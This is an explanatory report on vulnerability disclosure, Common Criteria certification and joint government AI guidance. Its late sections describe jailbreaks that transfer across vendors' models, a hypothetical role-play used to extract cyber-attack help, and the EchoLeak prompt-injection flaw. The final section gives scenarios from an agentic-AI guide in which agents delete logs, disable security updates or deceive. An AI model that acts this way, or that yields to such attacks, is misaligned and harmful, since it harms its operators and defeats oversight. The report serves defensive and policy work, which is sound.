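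Most flaws go no further, but if attackers start using this one, CISA can add it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. An entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. A failed attack counts as exploitation, even if the target was a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a proof of concept does not count. In early December 2026, the catalogue had 1,814 entries with a repair deadline, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*.

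In June 2026, CISA changed how it sets these deadlines for federal civilian agencies and announced the new rules in a notice on Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The deadline now depends on whether the machine faces the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. It can be 3, 14 or 60 days, or the next system upgrade, according to *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) in the Taiwanese outlet iThome. Most exploited flaws used to have deadlines of 14 to 21 days. An agency would have three days, including weekends, to patch the Utrecht researcher's firewall, which faces the internet and which an attacker could take over completely.

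The table shows who knows what as the case moves along.

| Stage | Who joins the group | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The researcher | Everything she has found |
| Report | The first maker's security team | The description and the proof of concept |
| Coordination | The coordinator and two other makers | The same, plus the planned release date |
| Early warning | Selected partner agencies | The product, the date and perhaps a temporary defence |
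| Publication | Everyone | The fix, the CVE record and the severity score |
| Exploited list | Everyone | That attackers are using the flaw |

### Warning partners during the embargo

Agencies publish little about how they warn each other before release day, but the Traffic Light Protocol gives them one way to do it. In the firewall case, the Dutch centre could tell its counterparts in London and Tokyo, under TLP:AMBER+STRICT, that a serious flaw in a named firewall will become public on the 14th, without sharing the proof of concept. The partners could then count the exposed firewalls in their own countries and make sure hospitals have staff on call that day. The product's name is still sensitive, since a skilled attacker who learned it would know where to look.

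European law now requires some early warnings. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting in their products since 11 September 2026. Successive reports have deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. They go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the maker sells the product. European agencies therefore no longer depend entirely on a maker's goodwill to learn of these flaws. But the reporting system will hold details of unfixed flaws, which makes it an attractive target for spies.

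### When a government finds the flaw itself

If someone at the NSA or GCHQ finds the firewall flaw, the agency could tell the maker and make every customer safer. Or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to enter the network of a foreign ministry that has the same firewall, which would leave hospitals at home exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The US and British governments call these competing interests "equities" and have published procedures for weighing them.

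The White House published the American procedure in November 2017 as the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, and other agencies have five business days to register an interest. A board with members from ten departments and agencies, including Treasury, State, Commerce and the intelligence services, tries to reach a consensus on whether to disclose the flaw and votes if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board decides to disclose, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year.

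Britain followed a year later, when GCHQ (2018) acknowledged that it does not disclose every flaw it finds and described how it decides. Officials say their default is to disclose. A technical panel, an equity board and an oversight committee consider each case and review every decision within twelve months, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The head of the NCSC makes the final decision, SecurityWeek reported, but can refer exceptional cases to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary.

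The American policy favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and GCHQ needs a "clear and overriding" national security benefit to keep one secret, in the words of IPCO's *The Equities Process*. These published tests are too similar to support SecurityWeek's suggestion, based on who decides in each country, that the US may give more weight to foreign operations and Britain to harm at home. The institutions differ more clearly. American departments that look after trade and diplomacy have a vote, while nearly all the British deciders seem to come from the intelligence community, as Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* complained on behalf of technology companies. But Britain has outside oversight from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who runs IPCO and has had a statutory duty to check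 the process since December 2022.

Outsiders can't judge how well either system works. The US government disclosed 39 previously unknown flaws in 2023, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, but it did not say how many it kept. Disclosures are also hard to interpret. When GCHQ reported a serious flaw to Microsoft, Lawfare pointed out that GCHQ might have just found the flaw and chosen to disclose it, used it until an opponent captured it, or caught someone else using it.

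Neither government promises to tell its allies anything. The American policy's options short of full disclosure include telling allied governments at a classified level and giving selected organisations a defence without explaining the flaw. Under the policy, an agreement with a foreign partner may also restrict what the US can disclose, so an ally that tells the US about a flaw can limit what it does with that information. Robert Hannigan, a former director of GCHQ, told The Cipher Brief that British staff discuss such flaws with NSA colleagues. Allies without that kind of contact will probably learn of a flaw only when the public does.

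An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can badly harm an ally. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw and, according to the National Audit Office, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. The NSA was not solely to blame, because many of those trusts had not installed the fix, but the trusts would have had far longer to install it if the agency had told Microsoft earlier.

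The NCSC has promised researchers outside government that anything they report to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed", as Townsend quoted in SecurityWeek. This promise is useful because GCHQ might otherwise exploit the flaws they report.

### The July 2026 guidance and its signatories

Five organisations issued the disclosure guidance on 15 July 2026: CISA, the NSA, the UK's NCSC, the Netherlands' NCSC and JPCERT/CC, Japan's main coordinator for software flaws. Australia, Canada and New Zealand did not sign it, although agencies from all the Five Eyes countries had issued a November 2024 advisory on the flaws that attackers exploited most in 2023, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. The 2024 advisory depended on knowing what attackers were doing, while the 2026 guidance depends on experience of dealing with researchers and companies. JPCERT/CC and the Dutch centre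 both have a lot of that experience. JPCERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 2004, and the Dutch centre published national guidelines in 2013.

The organisations don't explain how they chose each other, but expertise is the most likely reason. The document itself is a more reliable source for counting signatories than the NSA's press release, which lists the Japanese and Dutch partners but leaves out the British.

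Some of the advice goes further than common practice. Software makers should give a CVE number to flaws that their own staff find, look for other examples of the same mistake, and tell senior managers when a type of flaw keeps recurring. They should not make researchers sign blanket secrecy agreements, and they should let them test widely, since attackers will not respect limits on which addresses to probe. Researchers, however, should do only what is needed to confirm a flaw. Suppliers of software made only for governments should instead run disclosure programmes whose results stay private.

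*Policy Pulse* welcomed the guidance as the closest thing yet to an international consensus on disclosure programmes. It also noted that the guidance is not binding and does not change criminal law, so a company's promise of safe harbour cannot rule out prosecution.

### The load in 2026

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). This was more than twice the total for 2025, according to the security firm VulnCheck (cited in Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The timing fits that explanation. NIST (2026) counted only about a third more submissions in the first three months than a year earlier, so most of the extra flaws must have arrived after March. In June alone, software makers and researchers disclosed roughly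 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited in *Policy Pulse*.

By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited a fairly stable share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%. For 100,000 flaws, this would mean about 1,400. A security team that read every record would see more than 300 a day, of which attackers would exploit four or five. Suppose the team had an excellent filter that marked 10% of flaws as urgent and caught 90% of those that attackers went on to exploit. It would still mark 10,000 flaws, and attackers would exploit only 1,260 of them, about one in eight. A small office can't check 10,000 flaws, so it has to start with what it owns and what faces the internet, then consult the list of flaws known to be exploited.

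CISA's list is incomplete, though. It has gained about 1,800 entries in five years, while VulnCheck's percentage implies some 1,400 exploited flaws from less than one year. VulnCheck presumably uses a broader definition or more sources. The 1.4% figure also counts only flaws exploited so far. The Five Eyes agencies found that attackers keep succeeding with flaws for two years after publication, so some that look harmless now will become dangerous.

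Repairs have fallen much further behind than triage. By July, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in other people's software with its AI models, had found 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. About 91% of the findings that people had checked were real, according to *Policy Pulse*. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to project maintainers, according to a VulnCheck review covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of these 5,083 flaws. The true figure may be somewhat higher because some reports were recent and a ledger can lag behind repairs.

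These numbers put the usual 90-day disclosure deadline in doubt. That deadline suits makers who can fix a flaw in that time but may need pressure to do so. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Anthropic says that some have asked it to slow down to give them more time to design patches. If finders applied a strict deadline to thousands of unfixed flaws, they would publish many of them with no fix available. If they waited indefinitely, attackers with similar AI models could find the same flaws first. To save maintainers time, a finder with a powerful model should therefore do more before reporting a flaw: confirm that it is real, check for duplicates, rank it and, where possible, include a tested patch.

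Governments and companies are trying different remedies. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse through which AI developers, open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can avoid scanning the same software twice and agree on which patches should go out first. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, advises companies considering joining to think about liability and confidentiality. The networking company Cisco has begun to group related flaws under "umbrella" CVE numbers, giving each number the score of its most severe flaw. This saves work, but it conflicts with the July guidance and makes the CVE count lower than the number of flaws. *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA stopped its weekly bulletin of new flaws on 28 September. CISA also set out a plan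 that month for better CVE data, which *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes.

NIST no longer tries to analyse every record in the US National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts add severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records. They completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but never cleared a backlog that began in early 2024. On 15 April 2026, NIST said it would concentrate on priority flaws, such as those in critical software and those on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. It moved every backlogged record from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and will return to them only "as resources allow".

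Newer records outside the priority groups are labeled "Lowest Priority". NIST computer scientist Harold Booth said on the day of the announcement that the backlog was still growing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). At its record 2025 pace, the team could have completed about 37,000 records by mid-November, compared with more than 100,000 new ones. After the announcement, NIST asked experts for advice by 13 October on using AI to repair the database, according to *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (todb, 2026). For now, a foreign agency that relied on NIST's analysis needs another source for most flaws.

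### What happens when the flaw is in an AI model?

Disclosure of software vulnerabilities works mainly because everyone can refer to a flaw by one number, some company or project is responsible for the product, and customers can install a fix. All three conditions are harder to meet for a jailbreak, a prompt or technique that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse.

The same jailbreak can work on models from different companies. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used openly available models to search for strings of text that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though success rates varied widely. A tester at Singapore's institute could, for example, find a role-play, spread over twenty messages, that gets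 three companies' models to help plan a cyber-attack.

CVE numbers can serve as the shared identifier for flaws in some AI products. Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let an attacker steal data by sending an email with hidden instructions. That flaw belonged to one product, and Microsoft could say when it was fixed. The Singapore role-play is harder to identify. Someone could reword it in many ways, the companies may update their models without announcing it, and it might succeed in 61 of 100 attempts on one model and 4 of 100 on another. It would then be unclear whether this is one flaw or several, and whether the second model has it at all. A useful record would identify the technique rather than the exact words, and list the model version, the number of attempts and the number of successes for each company.

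Reporting can work very well when one company is responsible for the fix, as with a model it hosts itself. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company must fix its own, because there is no shared library that one team could repair. The tester needs a coordinator who knows the right person at each company, but no public body has a settled mandate to coordinate these reports for AI models. A May issue of *Policy Pulse* warned that a jailbreak of one leading model could affect hundreds of millions of downstream users. It argued that existing report forms, severity scores and timetables were not designed for such cases.

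**A fix that customers can install.** Customers of a hosted model don't have to install anything, because the company changes the model or its filters centrally. This is an advantage over firewalls, many of which stay unpatched for months. But a filter that blocks the Singapore role-play may miss a close variant, so it is harder to know when the fix is finished. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't repair the copies people already have, so no fix marks the end of an embargo. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to five months earlier, and called the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible", *Policy Pulse* reported.

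The main proposals borrow from software security. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) called for a standard AI flaw report, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company it may affect. The shared centre would be the most useful of these for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik has urged OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies to take a bigger part in the CVE programme, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Companies Urged to Enhance Role in CVE Program Amid Rising Vulnerabilities* (2026). This would help with flaws in AI products like Copilot and with the many ordinary software flaws that AI models find. It would do less for jailbreaks unless the programme also changed what counts as a flaw and how to describe it.

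An institute could act before anyone settles those questions. In the Singapore case, it could give the technique its own reference number and send the same report to all three companies on the same day, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT. When a company said it had a defence, the testers could try the role-play and several variants again. They could then publish the type of technique and its success rates before and after the defence, but withhold the working prompts while open-weight models remained vulnerable. An institute with links to its country's security services should also copy the NCSC's promise to disclose whatever outsiders report, because an intelligence agency might prefer to keep a jailbreak of a foreign company's model to itself.

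## How to accept another country's security certificates

Under mutual recognition, a laboratory in one country tests a product and other governments accept the result. A ministry choosing a firewall can then buy one that has already been tested, whereas disclosure deals with flaws after someone finds them. The maker also avoids paying for a separate test in every country where it sells.

The largest system of this kind uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for stating what a product should protect against and testing whether it does. Agencies in North America and Europe wrote it in the 1990s to replace their separate national standards. In 2026, sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database, which Czech researchers maintain, held 6,995 certification records, including expired ones. Its largest category was chips, smart cards and related devices, at 32.8%.

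### One firewall, from claim to certificate

A company in Ottawa that wants to sell a firewall to Japanese ministries would first write a security target. This document lists the threats the firewall should resist, the functions that resist them, and the parts of the product a laboratory will examine.

The company can write its own claims or adopt a protection profile, which sets the same minimum requirements for a whole type of product. The choice matters to the Japanese buyer because a company that writes its own claims can leave an awkward feature, such as remote access, outside the target. Two certified firewalls may then have passed quite different tests.

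Next, the company hires a laboratory licensed by the national certification body, which in Canada is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The laboratory reads the design documents, repeats some of the maker's tests, runs its own and tries to break into the product. It records its findings in a technical report that normally stays confidential. The certification body checks that the report follows the method and fits the evidence, but does not usually test the product again. If satisfied, it issues a certificate and publishes a shorter report. The Japanese ministry can read that report and the security target, but has to trust the Canadians about the rest.

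The certificate covers one version of the firewall in a particular configuration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends buying certified products but says that a certificate is not an endorsement or a warranty.

When a company updates a certified firewall, the new version may need to be re-evaluated. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which draws on international practice, has the clearest rules on this. A minor change, such as a correction to the manual, goes through a maintenance procedure without new security tests. A major change is one that may weaken the assurance behind the certificate, such as a repair to an exploitable flaw, and it requires re-evaluation. Customers therefore have to choose between installing an urgent fix and keeping the certified version, which still has the flaw. Governments that recognised each other's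 tests of AI models would face this problem far more often, because developers may change their models every few weeks.

### What the assurance levels mean

An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a standard package of checks. Each of the seven levels requires more from the maker and the laboratory than the one below. ISO (2026), the international standards body, publishes the individual components that make up the packages. A plus sign, as in "EAL 4+", means the maker has added components from outside the package.

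| Level | What the laboratory mainly adds | Attacker it has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Tests functions against the documentation and looks for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL 2 | Uses design information and the maker's own test results | Basic |
| EAL 3 | Expects fuller testing and checks controls at the development site | Basic |
| EAL 4 | Examines the detailed design and samples the source code | Somewhat better than basic |
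| EAL 5 | Checks a design in structured notation | Moderate |
| EAL 6 | Checks the whole source code against a structured design | Highly capable |
| EAL 7 | Checks mathematical proofs about the design | Highly capable |

A high level means that the laboratory closely examined whatever the target covered, not that the product is safer than one with a lower level. Simple devices can reach the top levels more easily because there is less to examine. Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists the Fort Fox data diode, a Dutch device that lets data travel in only one direction, at EAL 7+. The same list has one version of Microsoft's SQL Server 2022 database at EAL 4+ and a later version at EAL 2+, which does not show that the database got worse.

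### The worldwide arrangement

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) began in 1998 with agencies from Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the US. Some members issue certificates and accept those of others, while the rest only accept them. Members that only accept certificates get tested products without running a certification body, which is attractive to a small country.

Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates and 13 that only accept them. Five more countries (Jordan, Belgium, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus) joined as accepting members between December 2024 and August 2025, bringing the total to 36 members, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. There were also 18 issuers in January 2019, but since then the UK and New Zealand have stopped issuing certificates, and Poland and Qatar have started.

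The UK stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. Its NCSC said that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, that few British developers or buyers wanted certificates, and that running a national scheme was "no longer an appropriate use of our resources". The UK still accepts other members' certificates. New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing status in October 2021 to reflect how much work it was putting in. Both countries keep most of the benefit without the work of issuing certificates, which is sensible for them but leaves the remaining issuers to do the testing for everyone.

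**Becoming an issuer.** Under the arrangement's 2014 text, members must agree unanimously to admit a new member. A country that wants to issue certificates must show that its certification body is impartial and competent and that its laboratories meet international standards. Experts from other issuers then follow the body through real certification work, a procedure called shadow certification. They can ask to see the laboratory's reports and question the people who reviewed them. Poland joined as an accepting member in December 2018 and became an issuer in February 2023.

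**Checking issuers afterwards.** Peers are supposed to re-examine each certification body about every five years. A small team from other countries reads its procedures, reviews files from recent certifications and interviews staff. In the text, these assessments are "voluntary", and the arrangement is not legally binding. The main sanction is that other members may lose confidence in the issuer.

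**Declining to recognise a certificate.** A member may refuse if recognition would conflict with its own law, or for a particular use that involves classified information. Japan could accept the Ottawa firewall for its fisheries ministry but still require its own tests before connecting the firewall to a military network. The exception covers only that use, so the certificate remains valid elsewhere.

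Even when no exception applies, recognizing a certificate doesn't oblige anyone to buy the product. The US body that issues certificates, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), keeps a list of products for use in national security systems and expects them to follow profiles it has approved. *One Year of EUCC*, by the testing and certification company atsec, counts more than 238 evaluations under the Swedish, German and Italian schemes. Only 52 of those products reached the American list. A European certificate did not guarantee a place on it, though many of the makers may never have applied.

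### Why members agreed to recognise less

Members used to recognise one another's certificates up to EAL 4. The 2014 revision lowered the general limit to EAL 2, but recognition can reach EAL 4 for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which makers, laboratories and governments from several countries write together.

Under the old limit, two laboratories could each certify a firewall at EAL 4 using security targets that the makers had written themselves, which left buyers no good way to compare the results. Evaluators also had to use more judgement at higher levels, and governments could not easily tell whether a foreign evaluator's judgement was as strict as their own evaluators'. A collaborative profile specifies the tests for one type of product, so there is less to take on trust. The members also hoped that more specific tests would be quicker and cheaper.

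CCRA members still recognise a certificate above the limit, but only up to that limit. Germany's certifier, BSI, explains this policy in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Under the CCRA, the Dutch data diode with its mathematical proofs therefore counts abroad as an EAL 2 product, and no government has promised to give it more credit, though a foreign buyer can do so after reading the documents.

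### The European route

European governments kept a deeper agreement among themselves. Under SOG-IS (2010), named after a group of senior officials for information security, members recognised most certificates up to EAL 4. They recognised certificates up to EAL 7 in two technical domains: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with "security boxes", such as payment terminals built to resist tampering. In these domains, members had agreed which attacks a laboratory should try and what equipment and skills it needed. An issuer also had to qualify for each domain separately.

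The EU has turned this arrangement into law. Its Common Criteria-based scheme, the EUCC, has applied since 27 February 2025 under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). Certification remains voluntary, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*, but all 27 member states recognise a certificate issued by a body in any of them.

The EUCC has two levels, based on how hard the laboratory tried to break the product, rated from 1 to 5. "Substantial" covers ratings 1 and 2 (roughly EAL 1 to 3), and "High" covers ratings 3 to 5 (roughly EAL 4 and above). Ratings 4 and 5 are mostly limited to the two SOG-IS domains and a few listed profiles, although a national authority can approve exceptions. Manufacturers cannot certify their own products at either level.

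A body that wants to issue "high" certificates needs permission from its national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot certification. Peers from other countries must then assess it at least every five years, normally on site. They proceed as follows:

1. The team reads the body's policies and procedures.
2. It visits the body and, for work in a technical domain, the laboratory too, where it questions evaluators about specific attack methods.
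3. It drafts a report that grades each failing by how serious it is.
4. The body replies with comments and a schedule for putting things right.
5. A group of national authorities reviews the final report and gives an opinion. If the body misses its deadline for repairs, the opinion can be negative, and ENISA publishes it with the report.

National authorities also have to recheck at least 4% of certificates each year. A country with 100 certificates would recheck at least four, chosen by criteria such as product type and which laboratory examined the product. The sample is small, but a maker's product may be examined again.

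The move to the EUCC has closed the EU's older national schemes. The Dutch scheme stopped taking applications for new certificates on 27 February 2025, according to TrustCB, the company that ran it. Work already under way could continue for another year. As atsec notes, the EU's national schemes have not been allowed to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. This is a much bigger change than the British and New Zealand departures, because seven of the CCRA's 18 issuers are EU members. Those seven countries' certification bodies can, however, continue under the new rules.

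The two systems now need a way to work together. The CCRA's management committee adopted a policy on coexistence in March 2025, and CSEC, the Swedish certification body, has published a procedure for following both sets of rules. Discussion continued that autumn and the next. The programme for ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a talk at the Common Criteria conference in Rome, included the question of whether the EUCC had split the market further.

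A country outside the EU needs a formal agreement with the Union before the EU will recognise certificates the country issues under the EUCC. The country must have an independent public authority that can investigate and punish, a working procedure for disclosing flaws, and a legal remedy for complainants. For "high" certificates, it must also accept a joint system equivalent to peer assessment. Canada's certification body is part of its signals intelligence agency, and lawyers would need to assess whether it would count as independent enough.

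### Wide or deep

In 2012 the CCRA had 26 members and recognised certificates up to EAL 4 (Bergan, 2012, *The Norwegian Certification Scheme*). It now has 36 members and generally recognises certificates only up to EAL 2.

| Route | Who takes part | What they recognise | How they check each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRA | 36 countries | EAL 2, or up to EAL 4 with a collaborative profile | Peer assessment, with no force in law |
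| SOG-IS | A smaller group of European countries | EAL 4, or up to EAL 7 in two technical domains | Peer assessment, separately for each domain |
| EUCC | 27 EU states | "Substantial" and "high", with the top steps mostly for specialised hardware | Supervision and peer assessment required by law |

Membership probably wasn't the only cause. The 2014 reform also responded to complaints about cost and vague security targets, which would have arisen in a smaller group too. The EUCC is also a partial exception to the pattern, since it covers 27 countries, several of which have little experience of certification. They can recognise certificates at high levels because a shared law lets them inspect and correct one another. The CCRA is limited to the level that all its members are willing to trust, and it can't compel a weak issuer to improve.

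Acceptance also depends on what is being tested. SOG-IS members could accept each other's most thorough evaluations for smart cards, because the products are similar and a small community of laboratories knows the same attacks. It would have been much harder to agree on how to test an operating system that thoroughly.

### A lighter model for home devices

Most makers of baby monitors would never pay for a Common Criteria evaluation. In October 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency started the Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates consumer devices from one to four stars. A one-star device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password and receiving security updates. For two stars, the maker must also show that it considered security during design. For three stars, a laboratory analyses the software for known weaknesses, and for four, it tries to break into the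 device. The first two levels rely largely on the maker's declaration, which keeps the cost down.

Singapore then made separate agreements with Finland in October 2021, Germany in October 2022 and South Korea in October 2024. The German agreement shows how partners match unequal schemes. Germany has a single label, based on a manufacturer's declaration, which Singapore treats as equal to two stars. Germany in turn accepts devices with two or more of Singapore's stars. A camera maker in Munich can therefore enter Singapore's scheme without new tests, but it can't use its German label to claim four stars. The Finnish agreement starts at three stars because Finland requires a more thorough check.

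The first three agreements took four years, so this route is slower than joining the CCRA, where a country signs once to gain recognition from every member. Each agreement also covers only the two countries that sign it. Finland accepts Singaporean labels and Singapore accepts German ones, but Finland doesn't have to accept German labels as a result. Separate agreements did allow the partners to start early, with a narrow range of products and a common European standard for home devices, and to adjust the terms for each pair.

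France and Germany have done something similar for business products. Their cyber agencies recognise each other's "fixed-time" certificates, for which a laboratory finds what it can in a set number of days. A French evaluation of this kind takes about 25 to 35 working days of one person's time. The agreement, published by the French agency ANSSI, commits both sides to a "consistent and comparable level of assurance" and to open discussion of each other's technical judgement, which is easy to arrange with only two parties.

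### Complaints about certificates, and some replies

Manufacturers have long complained that evaluations are slow and expensive. Fixed-time tests and shared profiles help, as does a provision in the EU's 2025 amendment that lets a certification body cover a series of similar products with one certification. None of these helps much with a product that changes every month, because each important fix may still require another evaluation.

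A certificate can be issued after the certified version is known to have a serious flaw. In December 2022, Fortinet, an American maker of firewalls, warned that attackers were using a flaw in versions 7.0.0 to 7.0.8 of its FortiOS software to take over firewalls without a password. The Dutch scheme certified version 7.0.7 at EAL 4+ on 14 August 2023, about ten months after that version's release. Dutch intelligence services later reported that Chinese hackers had used the flaw to enter a defence research network in the Netherlands. The flaw was in a remote-access feature that may have been outside the security target, so the certificate could have been correct about what it covered. But it runs until August 2028, and a buyer who looked only for a certified version number would have chosen software with a known flaw.

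CCRA members limited the problem in 2019 by starting to archive certificates after five years unless the issuer extends them. Some issuers are stricter. In the sec-certs database, an American certificate issued in June 2026 for a Juniper network switch lasts two years, while a French one issued the same day for a smart-card program lasts five. A short validity period suits software, but a passport chip has to last for years and is hard to update anyway.

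Laboratories also have a conflict of interest, since the firms whose products they test pay them. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, argued in his textbook *Security Engineering* that makers will shop around for the most lenient laboratory or country. Mutual recognition makes that worse, because a lenient country's certificate is worth as much as a strict one's. Certification bodies are the main safeguard, since they review the laboratory's work and can take away its licence. The EUCC lets private companies act as certification bodies too. atsec's certification body has approved two of the company's own laboratories, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to certify products that they test. National authorities and accreditation bodies supervise this work, and peer assessors examine it at the "high" level. Even so, a sceptical foreign government would have good reason to ask for the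 peer assessors' reports before accepting a certificate.

The most serious complaint is that certified products turn out to have serious flaws. The best-known case is ROCA, a weakness in chips from the German company Infineon, which Nemec, Sys and colleagues described in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017). The chips created keys for RSA, a form of encryption in which the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the primes can impersonate the owner. To create keys faster, Infineon's software built each prime *p* from a formula:

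*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

Here *M* is a fixed number, the product of the first few dozen primes, so only *k* and *a* vary. In a 512-bit key, each prime should be about 256 bits long and nearly random. With this formula, *k* has 37 bits and *a* has 62, so the prime has 99 bits of randomness. An attacker can guess *a* and calculate *k* with a known mathematical method, and the researchers found a way to sharply reduce the number of guesses. They estimated that the rented computing needed to break a key would cost at most $80 for 1024 bits and $40,000 for 2048 bits. They could also recognise a weak key almost immediately from its public half.

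The faulty software was in devices certified at EAL 5+. At that level, laboratories can see source code, so evaluators presumably had access to the formula. They may have tested the quality of the random numbers and the chip's resistance to physical attacks without checking whether the formula wasted the randomness. Because other companies build certified products on certified chips, the mistake spread to identity cards, laptops and security keys in many countries.

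News of the flaw also spread slowly. The researchers told Infineon in February 2017, but Estonia, which had about 750,000 affected identity cards, did not hear until 30 August, when the researchers told it. In early November, it suspended the cards' certificates for online use until the owners updated them. EUCC rules would now require the chip maker to warn companies whose certified products depend on the chip. If a flaw probably affects the certificate, the maker must also send an analysis to the certification body or national authority. National authorities share the relevant information with each other and ENISA, leaving out how to exploit the flaw. If the maker can't repair an exploitable flaw, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. Under these rules, Estonia might have heard months earlier, although much would still have depended on Infineon's first assessment of how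 serious the problem was.

Infineon's chips had another flaw that certification missed. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab showed that someone with physical access to a chip could recover a secret key by measuring its electromagnetic signals during a calculation. He reported that the flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The attack is difficult and needs special equipment, but smart-card evaluations exist in large part to test resistance to such attacks, so this failure is harder to excuse than ROCA. It also suggests that repeated evaluations of similar chips are far from independent, since one laboratory may reuse another's results or look for the same known attacks.

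Defenders of the system can fairly reply that no test proves the absence of flaws and that uncertified chips may be worse. Laboratories also find problems that makers fix before certification, but the public rarely hears about them. Without a count of these fixes, outsiders can't tell how much good the evaluations do. Certifiers could at least make it easier to learn about flaws found later. The Canadian Centre now puts vulnerability notices on its Common Criteria page, including one on 23 October 2026 about three flaws in Citrix's NetScaler network products, so buyers looking for certificates will also see the warnings.

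## How to write joint guidance on AI, and who should sign it

The Common Criteria countries had a shared testing standard before they accepted each other's certificates. Governments are still writing their shared guidance on AI, and two groups are doing so separately. The Five Eyes cyber agencies advise organisations on using AI systems securely and on defending against attackers who use them. The AI safety institutes advise evaluators on how to test models. Each group published a major document in 2026, and neither document cites the other group's work.

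### The cyber agencies' guide to AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan a task and then acts through other software, for example by sending emails or changing files. Six agencies from the five countries wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide of about 30 pages for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Australia's cyber centre seems to have led. The NSA (2026) announced on 30 April that it was joining the Australians and listed the other four agencies as co-sealing the guide. The Australian release is dated 1 May.

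The guide sorts the risks into five groups and gives a scenario for each.

- **Privilege.** A company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every step.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer-support system checks an agent's permissions only once, at start-up. After an intruder gets into one component, the agent keeps acting on the old permission.
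- **Behaviour.** An agent that installs updates also deletes the firewall logs because a malicious insider asked it to. The agencies put misunderstood goals and deception in this group too. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure.** One agent in a chain invents an answer, the next accepts it as true, and the error spreads.
- **Accountability.** Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and nobody can work out which of them caused the mistake.

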